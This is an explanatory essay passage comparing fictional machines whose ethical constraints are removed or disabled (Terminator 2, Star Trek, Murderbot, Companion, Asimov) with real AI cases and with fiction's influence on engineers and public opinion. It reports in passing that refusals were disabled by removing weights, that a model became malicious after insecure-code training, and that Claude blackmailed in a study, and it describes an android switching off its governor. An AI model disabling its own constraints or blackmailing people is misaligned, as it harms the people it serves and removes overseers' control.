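In the animated film *The Iron Giant* (1999), a huge robot falls to Earth with a dent in its head and no memory of being a weapon. The damage seems to have removed its purpose, but its guns still come out by reflex when it sees a weapon, and it nearly kills a boy playing with a toy gun. As on the Qantas airliner, a protective reaction acts on false information. The blow also makes the robot gentler. Sandia's burned circuit boards showed that this is much too hopeful a picture of damage in general.

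In *Terminator 2* (1991), rebels in the future capture a machine built to kill people, reprogram it to protect a boy called John Connor, and send it back to his time. Its new instructions do not ban it from killing anyone else. The rebels made a realistic and common mistake, thinking about the new task and overlooking a limit that everyone would have taken for granted. John discovers this when the machine is about to shoot a bystander, and he orders it not to kill. The order covers only death, so the machine can still cripple people, and it then shoots a guard in the legs and says that he will live.

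Stories about tampering often treat a machine's ethics as something that can be switched off. In the *Star Trek: The Next Generation* episode "Descent, Part II" (1993), the android Data begins dangerous experiments on his best friend after his brother disables his ethical program. In "Equinox, Part II" (1999), from *Star Trek: Voyager*, a rival captain deletes the ethical subroutines of the ship's holographic doctor, who then cheerfully performs a harmful operation on a crew member. Both machines keep all their skills, and losing their ethics does not by itself make them hate anyone. Data's brother also has to feed him anger, and the doctor simply serves his new captain.

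The android in Martha Wells's *All Systems Red* (2017), which became the television series *Murderbot* in 2025, has disabled its governor, a module that punishes disobedience. It could now kill its clients, but it goes on protecting them and prefers to watch serials. The governor enforced the company's orders as well as protecting people. A constraint with enough control over a machine can also cause harm itself. The android explains that an earlier governor, made from the cheapest parts, broke down and caused it to kill 57 people, so it disabled the replacement to keep this from happening again.

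In the film *Companion* (2025), Josh owns a robot girlfriend, Iris, and controls her settings from his phone. He removes the limits on her aggression so that she will kill a wealthy man who attacks her and he can steal the man's money. Iris later gets hold of the phone and raises her own intelligence to the maximum. Whoever holds the phone controls both her constraints and her capabilities. Someone with a private copy of an open-weight model has similar control, except that the model cannot take over its own settings as Iris does.

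### How the real losses differ

In most of these stories, the machine loses its constraint all at once and people soon notice. Real machines usually lose only part of a constraint, as when compression makes a model answer more harmful requests, and the loss can go unnoticed for months, like the wire across the gate switch.

Motives in fiction also differ from those in real cases. People who weaken a real constraint often only want to finish a job sooner, or do not know they are weakening one. Such cases make poor drama, because a story needs someone to blame and a moment when the danger becomes plain. A scanner zone that is half a metre too small provides neither until someone is hurt. Asimov comes closest to the real pattern, but even his story ends with a robot that resents being inferior to people. His character Susan Calvin believes only the First Law keeps robots from turning on their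 masters, but a language model that has lost its refusals mostly just answers more requests.

Some real cases resemble the switch in fiction. A reversed reward at OpenAI trained a model to produce what its raters had marked down. Removing a few critical weights from another model largely disabled its refusals but not its skills, much as in *Star Trek*. But after GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, it gave malicious answers only some of the time, so someone who asked it one or two questions might have noticed nothing.

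### What engineers and the public took from the stories

Asimov's best-known reader among engineers was Joseph Engelberger, who founded the robot maker Unimation and worked with the inventor George Devol to bring Devol's Unimate, the first industrial robot, to market. Clarke repeats an account that Engelberger traced his interest in robots to reading *I, Robot* as a teenager. The book came out in 1950, when he was 25, so if he did read the stories as a teenager, he probably read them in magazines. He later asked Asimov to write the foreword to his robotics manual.

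The stories drew Engelberger to robots, but that does not mean the laws shaped his machines. Asimov, who got his information mainly from Unimation, mentioned in his introduction to the 1982 collection *The Complete Robot* that real industrial robots had built-in safety features. Those robots could not recognise a person, let alone judge harm, so factories relied on fences and interlocks.

The laws have had a clearer influence on written rules. Murphy and Woods framed their laws of responsible robotics as a reply to Asimov, and in 2010 a group convened by British research funders drew up five principles that recast his laws as duties of people. In 2024 Google DeepMind described a "robot constitution" for machines that choose their own tasks, partly inspired by the Three Laws, and it later named its safety benchmark ASIMOV. The company summarised the constitution's first rule as a ban on injuring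 people, without the clause about inaction. Nestor 10's First Law had been cut down in the same way. In addition to the written rules, the robots stopped if the force on their joints grew too large, and a person with an off switch kept them in sight.

Fiction's effect on public belief is harder to measure. Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed more than a thousand British adults for a study published in 2019, and a quarter thought AI meant robots. The researchers described eight common visions of AI, four hopeful and four fearful, and only two caused more excitement than concern. The survey shows which stories people know and how they feel about them, but people also learn about AI from the news and at work.

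Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter reported in 2018 that people who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This is closer to evidence that films affect opinion, although people who already dislike such weapons may choose different films.

Stories may also influence AI models, whose training text includes them. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that stories had influenced Claude, and Claude's blackmail rate fell after training that included stories of AIs behaving well. That training also included texts about Claude's constitution, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from the stories.
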